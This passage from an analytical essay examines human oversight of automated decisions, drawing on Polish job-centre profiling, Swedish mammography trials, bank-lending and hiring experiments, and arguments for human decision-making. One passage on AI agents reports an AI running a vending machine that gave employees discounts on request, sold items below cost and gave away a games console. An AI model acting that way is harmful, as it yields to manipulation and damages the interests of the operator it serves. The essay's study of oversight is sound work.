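Outside experiments, researchers often know only how frequently officials depart from a system's output. A well-known example is Poland, where job centres used an automated system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a civil society publication on technology and rights, staff conducted a computer-based interview, and the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

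Clerks could reject the computer's choice of profile. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, reports early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. This low rate alone does not prove that the clerks were rubber-stamping the computer's choices. If the system chose the wrong profile in 1% of cases, clerks who corrected exactly those cases would have the same override rate as clerks who changed 1% of profiles at random.

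An override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Clerks who change 10 of every 1,000 profiles can correct at most 10 errors. If 50 of the 1,000 profiles were wrong, the clerks caught at most 20% of the errors, and if 200 were wrong, at most 5%. An auditor therefore needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate, for example from experts who assess a random sample of cases without seeing the computer's choice.

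In Poland, the constraints on clerks are stronger evidence of a problem than the override figure. Clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if a decision was later questioned. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. Clerks in that position would probably leave many errors uncorrected, however accurate the system was. The override figure may also understate their influence, because a clerk who entered the interview answers might have affected the profile without recording an override.

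A higher override rate does not prove good oversight either. The recruiter at the start of this section overrode 53 of 1,000 decisions, very close to the number of errors the software made. An inspector who knew only those two totals might be impressed, although the recruiter had made the results worse.

Judges seem to override software far more often than the Polish clerks did. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, judges in one trial followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several other studies report frequent overrides. One study found that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. The average for all judges may not show this, so a court that wanted reviewers to improve on the software would need to find out which judges do.

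### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard practice in Sweden.

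In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk of cancer. One radiologist read each low-risk or intermediate-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
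| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening detected more cancers in the AI group with no rise in false alarms, and Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure. The trial did not examine whether fewer women died.

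These results justify adding AI to a team of radiologists, but they don't show that radiologists improve on the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone. People who design oversight can still learn from how the hospitals divided the work. The hospitals used the software to direct a second reader to the women most likely to need one, rather than asking every radiologist to check every output equally.

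In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score was high enough, the case went to a conference of radiologists even when neither of the first two had flagged it. This worked better than conventional double reading. An employer could do something similar by having recruiters assess CVs before they see the software's score, then discussing only the CVs on which they and the software disagree.

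### The bankers' final say

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested a human in the loop at a large German savings bank. They trained an AI system to predict whether borrowers would repay personal loans, and its predictions were correct 73% of the time. 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The bankers had the final say on whether to recommend investing, and earned ten euros if their recommendation on a randomly chosen loan was correct.

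The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases, so they were not rubber-stamping its output. But their accuracy was three percentage points lower than that of the AI alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Since the only choices were to invest or not, each departure from the AI's recommendation either corrected an error or introduced one. The figures imply that the bankers introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

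Yang and colleagues then gave advice to the bank's customers, who could invest money the researchers provided. Customers were more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than from AI alone, especially on riskier loans. Because the advice was mostly good, following it earned them more. In a further experiment, the banker's involvement seemed to make people trust the advice emotionally, but there was no evidence that they thought it was more accurate.

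In this experiment, a banker's presence increased customers' trust without making the advice more accurate. That trust is a benefit when the advice is good, since customers have to follow advice to gain from it. But it could make them equally willing to follow bad advice, which supports Green's worry about false assurance.

### What successful reviewers have

The bankers had expertise and an incentive to be right, but they saw the same seven facts about each loan that the AI had used, so they could correct it only by judging the same data differently. The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD formed their own view before anyone considered the AI's result. A recruiter who can phone a former employer, or who knows that a particular qualification is hard to get, has independent information of a kind the bankers lacked.

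Sánchez hypothesizes that it also helps if reviewers can check an output easily, though no study has tested this directly. Sánchez contrasts the mammography results with a trial of GPT-4, a model much weaker than today's. Physicians who used it to diagnose complicated written cases scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. A radiologist can look at a marked area of an image and judge whether it is suspicious, but a physician checking a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, a score of 52 with no reasons is close to the worst output to give a recruiter, and a note that the software could not find a required licence is much better.

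Feedback may matter even more. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten papers included feedback on outcomes.

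When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both, they did better than that benchmark by 0.30, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. This makes sense, because someone who never learns when the AI was wrong cannot learn which of its explanations to distrust. But the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, and none of them varied feedback experimentally.

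Recruiters get very poor feedback because they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done, while bankers eventually learn whether borrowers repaid. If feedback is as important as Berger and colleagues suspect, hiring is one of the harder areas for a human reviewer to improve on software, even though the AI Act treats it as high-risk.

Reviewers need both time and practice to catch a system's errors. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their hospitals introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study compared only three months before with three months after, so other changes may explain the drop. If the drop does reflect a loss of skill, an employer that tests its recruiters only before introducing the software could later rely on abilities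 they no longer have.

### Agents that carry out long tasks

All of these reviewers judged separate outputs, such as a score or a diagnosis. An *AI agent* plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, using other software. For example, an employer might ask an agent to fill a vacancy, and it could write the advertisement, decide where to post it, search for candidates, exchange messages with them and send rejections.

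Small error rates add up over such a task. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being seriously wrong. The chance of at least one serious error is about 87%. If a person checked every action, caught 30% of the errors and never overrode a correct action, the chance would still be about 75%. Checking only the finished shortlist would take less time, but the reviewer would miss good candidates who never saw the advertisement.

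*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic later repeated the test with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. No single output caused these losses, and a reviewer approving one discount at a time might not have noticed the pattern.

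Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act fit agents poorly. Those duties depend on a person being able to follow what the system is doing as it happens, but agents may act too quickly and in too many places, particularly when they direct other agents. Article 14 also requires a way to stop the system in a safe state. Stopping a recruiting agent, however, does not undo two hundred rejections it has already sent, and there may be no earlier state to return to.

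They also doubt that emergency shutdown works, because someone has to anticipate the events that should trigger it. This is a stronger objection to automatic shutdown than to the "stop" button in Article 14, since a person can press a button for a reason that nobody foresaw. But the person still has to notice the problem, which is hard in a log of several thousand actions.

The Act is also weak in how it assigns responsibility for oversight. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it does not clearly require deployers to implement a provider's more complex oversight measures, although a court might find that requirement in the deployer's duty to follow the provider's instructions. The provider may also know too little to write good instructions, because companies often build agents on another company's model and the Act does not require that company to disclose enough about how the model behaves.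 A recruiting agent would probably count as high-risk and so fall under Article 14, but many general office agents would not.

Close supervision also removes much of the reason for using an agent. An employer that has to approve all 200 actions may prefer to do the work itself, and a recruiter who is constantly asked for approval may start accepting requests without reading them. Researchers know little about what people do in this position. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, finds that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Approval rates from real use would help, but they would be as ambiguous as the Polish override rate, because a user who approves 99% of an agent's requests may be careless or may have an agent that is nearly always right.

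A more practical arrangement would reserve human review for actions that are hard to undo. The employer could let the agent search and draft freely but require a recruiter's approval before it sends a rejection, makes an offer or deletes an application. If 12 of the 200 actions were of this kind, the recruiter could spend several minutes on each. Someone would have to identify those actions in advance, and might overlook one, such as choosing where to advertise.

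## Whether reviewers reduce discrimination

A recruiter can correct a system's mistakes and still make discrimination worse. Suppose hiring software assesses equal numbers of qualified women and men, and wrongly rejects 20 of the women and 10 of the men. If a recruiter reverses the rejections of 4 women and 8 men, wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 18, but 16 of those 18 are women. Researchers therefore have to find out who benefits from the corrections to learn whether review protects people from discrimination, and few have done so.

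### Professionals who knew that the advice was biased

The largest experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used the applicants' sex and nationality along with their age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" version left out sex and nationality. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

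Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to hire for the adding task or to lend money to. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Users of the generic AI were warned that it took sex and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so users could see when a man received a plus for his sex.

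The professionals followed both AIs equally often, but not very often. Even when an AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Despite the warning, they rated the generic AI as no less fair than the other.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The researchers' estimates imply that the professionals chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. Germans choosing between an Italian and a German picked the Italian about 44% of the time, while Italians showed almost no preference.

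The fair AI reduced the preference for women, and the generic AI moved choices towards men and Germans. The researchers describe the generic AI's effect on gender discrimination in two ways. Their report for the Commission says that it reduced discrimination against men overall, and that a bias against women appeared among male professionals. In their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues write that it turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. In both accounts, the professionals passed on some of the AI's preference for men.

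The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italian applicants, and it influenced Italian professionals most. The fair AI did not remove German professionals' preference for German applicants. It did not use nationality, but the professionals could still see each applicant's nationality.

This design can show that sex and nationality influenced choices on average, but not that a particular man lost because of his sex, which a court would want to know in a claim of direct discrimination. The researchers also began by asking the professionals which sex and nationality they would favour. A sensible employer would not ask its recruiters that, and the question may have encouraged the professionals to take those characteristics into account.

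### Recruiters who could not see candidates' sex

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled over 27 months from April 2023. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each job, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 people. An AI system first offers 100 suggestions, which the recruiter can examine or skip. Recruiters examined the suggestions for 37,070 jobs and skipped them for the other 21,695.

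Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were on each list by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Group of candidates | Women's rate divided by men's rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 AI suggestions | 0.64 |
| The AI's top suggestions, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.70 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| People whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.81 |
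| People whom recruiters found themselves after examining the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who examined the list | 0.85 |

The recruiters' choices from the AI's list were more balanced between men and women than the AI's top suggestions. For the jobs where recruiters examined the list, their choices raised the ratio from 0.71 to 0.79, which closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The AI's figure of 0.70 covers all jobs, including those where recruiters ignored its list.

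That comparison is fairly strong because it concerns the same jobs. It is harder to tell whether recruiters were fairer with the AI (0.85) than without it (0.81), because they chose when to use it, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. If they used it more for jobs that suited many of the women in the database, the ratio would have been higher even if the AI had no effect on the recruiters. Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the suggestions improved the recruiters' later searches, but to test this convincingly, researchers would have to choose at random which jobs the recruiters used the AI for.

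Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and sex, so recruiters are unlikely to have balanced their lists deliberately, although a CV may contain clues. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned old biases from when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, the recruiters may have improved on the AI partly because they no longer had that information. Because no recruiters in the study could see names, its results cannot separate the effect of hiding this information from the effect of human review. Employers whose recruiters see candidates' names therefore cannot assume they will get the same result.

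Closer attention from recruiters may also have helped. When recruiters worked without the list, the ratio was 0.69 for the CVs they saw in their search results or opened, and 0.81 for the people they contacted. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers consider a plausible reason why the ratios varied from month to month.

None of these ratios shows unlawful discrimination, because they compare the people selected with everyone in the database, qualified or not. As with the forklift licences discussed earlier, a low ratio can arise even if recruiters treat qualified women and men alike.

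Different occupations probably don't explain the whole gap. When Kaya and Bogers compared candidates only with others in the same job category, women still had a lower chance than men in about 85% of the 87 categories. But a single category includes people with very different qualifications, and Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired. The recruiters' ratios fall on either side of the American four-fifths threshold, which is not a legal test in Denmark.

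### Whether reviewers notice a pattern

In most hiring, reviewers can see names. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI advice. They based the AI's racial preferences on estimates of bias in real systems. Names and affinity group memberships indicated whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The candidates were equally qualified men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

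HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, people followed its preferences. When it was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time, which made them only slightly less biased than the AI. Even people who thought the AI's advice was poor could be influenced by it. This matters because, in a survey HCAMag cites, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

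The contrast with the 55% in the Commission's experiment may come from how similar the candidates were. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good, so the AI's advice could break a tie. The Italian and German professionals chose between people who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had their own views about which of these mattered. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

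This experiment cannot show whether participants discriminated directly, because it does not reveal why each of them chose as they did. Some may have trusted the AI without thinking about race, and British law is unclear about recruiters who rely on a biased score in good faith. The experiment also cannot show how the same participants would have treated women.

Kyra Wilson told HR Dive that people were willing to accept the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Another experiment suggests that bias has to be very obvious before people reject it. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) analysed the choices of 294 people who played hiring managers online. They saw each candidate's photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. They judged 20 pairs of candidates alone, 20 with AI advice and then another 20 alone.

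In 14 of the 20 pairs with AI advice, a man competed against a woman, and the AI recommended the same sex every time. If an unbiased AI were equally likely to prefer either candidate, this would happen about once in 8,000 times. Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified. Afterwards, Kuhl and Bush asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the tool, and only eight mentioned a systematic bias. The question was optional, so others may have noticed the bias without saying so.

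Anyone who had counted the recommendations by sex would have found the bias within minutes. Recruiters have little reason to keep such a count, and in ordinary work the 14 decisions might be spread over several weeks and vacancies.

### Explaining the advice to reviewers

Kuhl and Bush also tested whether explanations helped. Half the participants saw a sentence explaining each recommendation, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher. The sentence was plausible but misleading, because in mixed pairs the AI's choice depended only on sex. The EU's highest court has suggested that such explanations may satisfy the GDPR, provided that they reflect what the system really did, but a recruiter reading the sentence could not check whether it did.

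Explanations made no clear difference to how often participants followed the AI, but they seemed to affect the choices participants made alone afterwards. Those who had seen no explanations shifted towards candidates of the sex the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted towards the other sex. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked a reaction against the AI, but they did not test this. The finding comes from only 130 people, split into four groups, because the researchers counted only decisions between candidates with equal total scores.

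A recruiter who starts favouring women after using software that favoured men is still discriminating, since the law protects both sexes. Two candidates with equal total scores aren't necessarily equally suitable. An employer might lawfully prefer one with more experience to one with more education, so a court would need to know what the job required.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried telling reviewers about the bias itself. They asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole, using profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts, and made the advice right half the time for each group.

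They then measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white prisoners. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points without AI to 11.1 with the charts, and the gap between male and female prisoners fell from 24.5 to 11.0. However, participants made only 8 decisions alone, compared with 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and gaps measured from fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance. When a participant judges only four Black and four white prisoners, one extra mistake changes the gap by 25 points.

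The last column below shows the average gap for people who judge both races equally well and are right 60% of the time, which is about how accurate the participants were:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported racial gap (points) | Gap from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | About 27 |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 | About 19 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | About 14 |

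Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort their results. But the reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at much the same rate as chance gaps would. The experiment therefore gives little reason to believe the charts made anyone fairer. A better test would use the same number of decisions in every condition.

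The measure also does not distinguish between a participant who was less accurate about white prisoners and one who was less accurate about Black prisoners, so it cannot show which group was worse off. The researchers made criminal history unrelated to race and sex. This helped them isolate the participants' own bias, but the experiment could not then test indirect discrimination through factors such as prior convictions.

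### Preferences, incentives and candidates off the list

Reviewers who notice a bias may still not resist it, since the professionals in the Commission's experiment had been explicitly warned. The 13 whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed afterwards generally saw their role as representing their employer, were reluctant to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer instructions on when to override an AI. A recruiter who believes the employer wants the highest predicted performance may regard a biased score as useful information.

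The experiment also rewarded that attitude, because the discriminatory AI was more accurate. Following it would have produced hires who solved about 65 sums on average, compared with 61 for the fair AI and 60 for the people its users actually chose. This advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers did not test the AI on a separate group of applicants. Even a real advantage would not generally make direct sex discrimination lawful in Britain.

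Recruiters at Jobindex faced no obvious conflict of this kind. Jobs with a more balanced list of contacts received no fewer positive replies from candidates. This suggests that recruiters could contact more women without making their own results look worse, though it doesn't show that the candidates were equally good.

Reviewers can also add their own biases to the system's. In the Commission's experiment, professionals who had expressed a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, and neither AI consistently strengthened or weakened this tendency.

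Sometimes the two biases offset each other. Suppose recruiters alone would choose the woman in 54 of 100 mixed pairs, and software that favours men brings this down to 50. The totals are equal, but some men may have lost because of the recruiters' bias and some women because of the software's. Equal totals would not necessarily defeat their discrimination claims, and the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal*. An employer that checks only the final totals could miss both biases.

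The Danish recruiters also had the advantage of being able to search Jobindex's whole database, while participants in the Commission's experiment had to choose one of the two applicants on the screen. The candidates the recruiters found through their own searches were more balanced (0.88) than those they took from the AI's list (0.79). The combined ratio of 0.85 is closer to 0.88, which suggests that most of the people they contacted came from their own searches.

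A recruiter who sees only the 100 applicants that software ranked highest cannot help a woman it ranked 101st. Article 14 of the AI Act does not expressly require that overseers see the people a system left out. An employer that wants review to reduce discrimination could let recruiters search all the applications, or add some randomly chosen applicants to each shortlist.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions and review the overrides, because testing the AI alone would miss any bias that reviewers add. Such monitoring requires data on sex or ethnicity, which recruiters perhaps should not see. Jobindex stopped asking new candidates for their sex in 2021 to keep recruiters from considering it. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer candidates' sex from first names to find out whether women were disadvantaged. This worked well, but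 a first name cannot reveal a disability. An employer could collect such details on a separate form and give them only to the people who analyse the results.

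## Whether people are owed a human decision when a machine decides better

Suppose an employer found through monitoring that its software chose better staff than its recruiters did and treated women and men more equally. A rejected applicant might still say that a person should have decided. Because recruiters would have made more errors and discriminated more, she would need a reason that does not depend on the result.

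The assumption that a machine decides better is sometimes realistic. *Man and machine* describes a study of bail decisions in which judges tended to release high-risk defendants charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. In simulations, an algorithm made better decisions and reduced racial disparities. In another study, however, a risk tool produced more false positives than judges did.

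It is also not always clear what "better" means. Cox (2026) argues that building a machine usually requires someone to fix its objectives in advance, even when people are unsure which values should govern the decision. Bail software's prediction about whether a defendant will return for trial is right or wrong, but no later event shows that seven years was the right sentence for a robbery.

The arguments for a human decision differ between a criminal sentence, where a judge may have to choose between five and fifteen years, and a routine benefit payment, which an office calculates from a claimant's income and rent. This section assumes that software would replace the judge or the official entirely. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, makes the same assumption about appellate judges because it brings out the values at stake more forcefully.

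Huq found no general right to a human decision, but an argument too weak to establish that right could still justify a human decision in some cases. Or it might justify only human review on appeal, or better procedures that a machine could also follow, such as giving reasons.

### Being treated as an object

Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable. German lawyers often test for a violation with the *object formula*, which forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. *Objektformel* (Bratiloveanu, 2014) traces the formula to the mid-twentieth-century lawyer Günter Dürig, who developed it from Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means.

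A claimant could argue that software treats her as an object when it reduces her life to a few numbers. But the Federal Constitutional Court, which applied the object formula to telephone surveillance in 1970, doubted that such a general formula could decide a case. It reasoned that people are often objects of the law, because they must obey it whatever their interests, and that a violation of dignity requires more, such as treatment that calls into question whether the person counts as a subject at all.

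Working out a payment from someone's rent and income does not do that, whether a clerk or a program does the sum. Human officials also apply rules to people, and claimants have good reason to want this, because a clerk who ignored the rules could favour friends. German law reflects the distinction. Since 2017, it has let federal authorities issue fully automated decisions if a legal provision permits them and the official would have had no discretion.

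The argument for a human decision is stronger for a long prison sentence. Susienka argues that decisions by even an accurate and unbiased AI lack *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. On this view, someone sentenced to life in prison, or denied cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what that means. A judge can appreciate it partly because judges can also fall ill, lose their families or go to prison.

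If Susienka is right, a human on appeal would come too late for a defendant who has already spent months in prison on a machine's decision. A judge who approves the software's sentence in two minutes doesn't give the defendant recognition either, so the argument requires a judge who really considers the case. But if the software is more accurate, insisting on a judge means some people will spend years in prison because of mistakes the software would have avoided. They could reasonably reply that respecting people includes taking care not to imprison them by mistake.

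### Cases that no rule foresaw

Binns (2022) makes a different argument in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, that only human judgement can meaningfully serve *individual justice*. This is the idea that a decision-maker should judge each case by its own facts and not by comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them.

Suppose a benefit claimant's savings are over the limit because she is holding money that her neighbours collected for a funeral. A system that checks only her bank balance will refuse her. An official can ask about the money and consider the limit's purpose before deciding. *Street-Level Algorithms* compares algorithms with such officials and argues that algorithms make illogical decisions in new or extenuating circumstances because they are corrected too late. The system learns that funeral money is different only after it has refused someone and a person has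 corrected it. This is less true of software built on a current language model, which can read the claimant's explanation, though someone must still give it the authority to act on it.

A system can be more accurate overall and still fail everyone with an unusual case. Imagine 1,000 ordinary claims and 20 unusual ones:

| Who decides | Errors in 1,000 ordinary claims | Errors in 20 unusual claims | Total errors |
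|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Software | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Software for ordinary claims, officials for unusual ones | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The software decides better than the officials, but the 20 people with unusual claims have no chance. It would be best to send only those 20 to an official. Individual justice therefore supports letting people reach a human when their case does not fit, rather than having a human decide every claim. The 20 are hard to find, but claimants often know best when something about their case is unusual.

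But people differ in how well they can explain this. Binns warns that applying human judgement unevenly can itself create inequities in individual justice. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* raises a related objection, predicting that letting pupils appeal against machine-set grades would make outcomes more regressive than leaving the grades to the machine. It also notes that appeals can add errors as well as remove them. It favours complaints that the whole system works badly, but these would not help the woman with the funeral money.

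Human officials may also give people less individual attention than Binns's argument assumes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines whether judges already follow something like a rule. It discusses earlier research that analysed British bail decisions as *fast and frugal trees*, short series of yes-or-no questions, any of which can decide the case. A defendant gets little individual justice from a judge who decides bail by asking only three such questions.

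But a judge who usually follows a rule can still depart from it if the law allows it. A sentencing judge with a range of five to fifteen years has wide discretion. A benefits official bound by a strict savings limit may have none. In that case, replacing the official with software takes no individual justice away from the claimant, who needs a better rule or an official who can make exceptions.

### Having a hearing

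*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) draws its case for a hearing from two legal theorists. Lon Fuller held that a court's judgment is distinctive because the affected person can take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron adds that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. A hearing can therefore be valuable even when it does not change the decision.

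Psychologists have found that people tend to consider a process fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when what they said had little influence, because giving them the chance acknowledges them as members of the community. But they must feel that someone listened, so a hearing before an official who has already signed the refusal may be worse than no hearing.

It is harder to say whether the listener must be human. Fuller's argument would rule out machines that could not respond to reasons. But today's language models can answer an argument and change a result because of it, so a defender of human hearings has to argue that the listener must also understand what the speaker has at stake.

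Chen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people see it this way. In their larger experiment, 5,086 Americans read about John Smith, who was refused bail after police found him with four pounds of marijuana. Either a judge or an algorithm made the decision, and the text described both as highly accurate. Some participants read that Smith had a hearing. When the algorithm decided, he spoke to a computer that transcribed what he said and assessed his credibility and emotions.

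Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.58 points less fair than the judge's on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points, with no clear difference in this effect between the judge and the algorithm. Ratings rose by 0.30 points when it was possible to work out how much each factor had counted. If these effects add up, an algorithmic procedure with both features seems about as fair to participants as a judge's procedure with neither.

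The participants' other answers suggest why they preferred the judge. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The feeling that Smith had no voice accounted for only 2%. The 2% estimate depends on assumptions the researchers could not check, but it gives little support to the idea that people find a hearing before a machine meaningless.

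In practice, many benefit claimants never get a hearing. An official decides from the paperwork, so replacing the official with software does not take a conversation away from the claimant. The value of being heard is a reason to offer claimants a conversation when the office plans to refuse them or accuse them of fraud. In sentencing, the defendant can normally speak before the judge decides, and automation would take away that opportunity.

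### Someone who answers for the decision

Human Rights Watch concedes that a well-trained algorithm may sentence more "rationally" than a hungry, angry or prejudiced judge, but objects that relieving the judge of responsibility for taking years of someone's liberty offends human dignity. Its objection is about answerability, which involves giving reasons for a decision and bearing responsibility for it.

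Requiring reasons for decisions does not clearly favour human judges over machines. Cox argues that judges do not provide the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines, so the need for explanation is not a reason to prefer judges. A judge's written reasons are still useful because a higher court can examine whether they justify the sentence, but software could also produce written reasons for a court to examine.

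Responsibility is harder to transfer to a machine. Software cannot resign, apologise sincerely or feel troubled by a criminal sentence. For benefit payments this hardly matters, since a minister or the head of an agency can answer for the whole system without deciding each claim. Large offices already work this way, and a clerk who follows the manual usually bears little personal responsibility for what it requires.

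A minister can answer for a sentencing system too, but only for how it treats defendants in general. Someone who believes that an individual must answer for taking away a person's liberty will want a judge who chose that sentence for that defendant. The judge must also be free to choose differently. Otherwise the judge is only there to take the blame, like the operators Elish calls "moral crumple zones".

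### A prison sentence and a benefit payment

*Artificial Administration in Action*, by Daly, compares two real cases that resemble these examples. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score. Daly sees the ruling as an attempt to fit a bureaucratic tool into sentencing, which is a moral judgement. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from benefit recipients. Daly considers it a straightforward failure to respect the norms of administrative justice.

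Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income. A casual worker might have earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden earnings while she was claiming. She could have quickly explained the mistake to anyone with the power to correct it.

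The method was wrong, so this was not a case of a machine deciding better. It shows that claimants need an accurate rule, an explanation of how the office reached its figure, and someone who can cancel the debt before they have to pay it. It does not show that an official should also have approved every correct payment. That approval could delay money people need for food, and they would gain little from it under any of the four arguments.

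All four are strongest in serious criminal sentencing, where the judge has wide discretion, the defendant's life story may matter, and the state is condemning the defendant as well as calculating a penalty. But the label "criminal" is not a reliable guide to whether a decision has these features. A fixed fine for speeding is more like the benefit payment. Stopping a disabled person's only income because they missed an appointment is closer to criminal sentencing, particularly if the official must judge whether they had a good excuse.

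### What people prefer

In most surveys, people tend to prefer human decision-makers. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred a human. Telling participants about the human's expertise raised that majority by only three percentage points, so most participants seem to have already assumed the human was an expert.

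To learn whether people want a human decision-maker for its own sake, researchers have to hold performance constant. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) did this in part of *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, a study of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. The British participants considered Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, and marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). When the AI was as fast and as accurate as the public servants, the average answer was 45.4, a slight but real preference for public servants.

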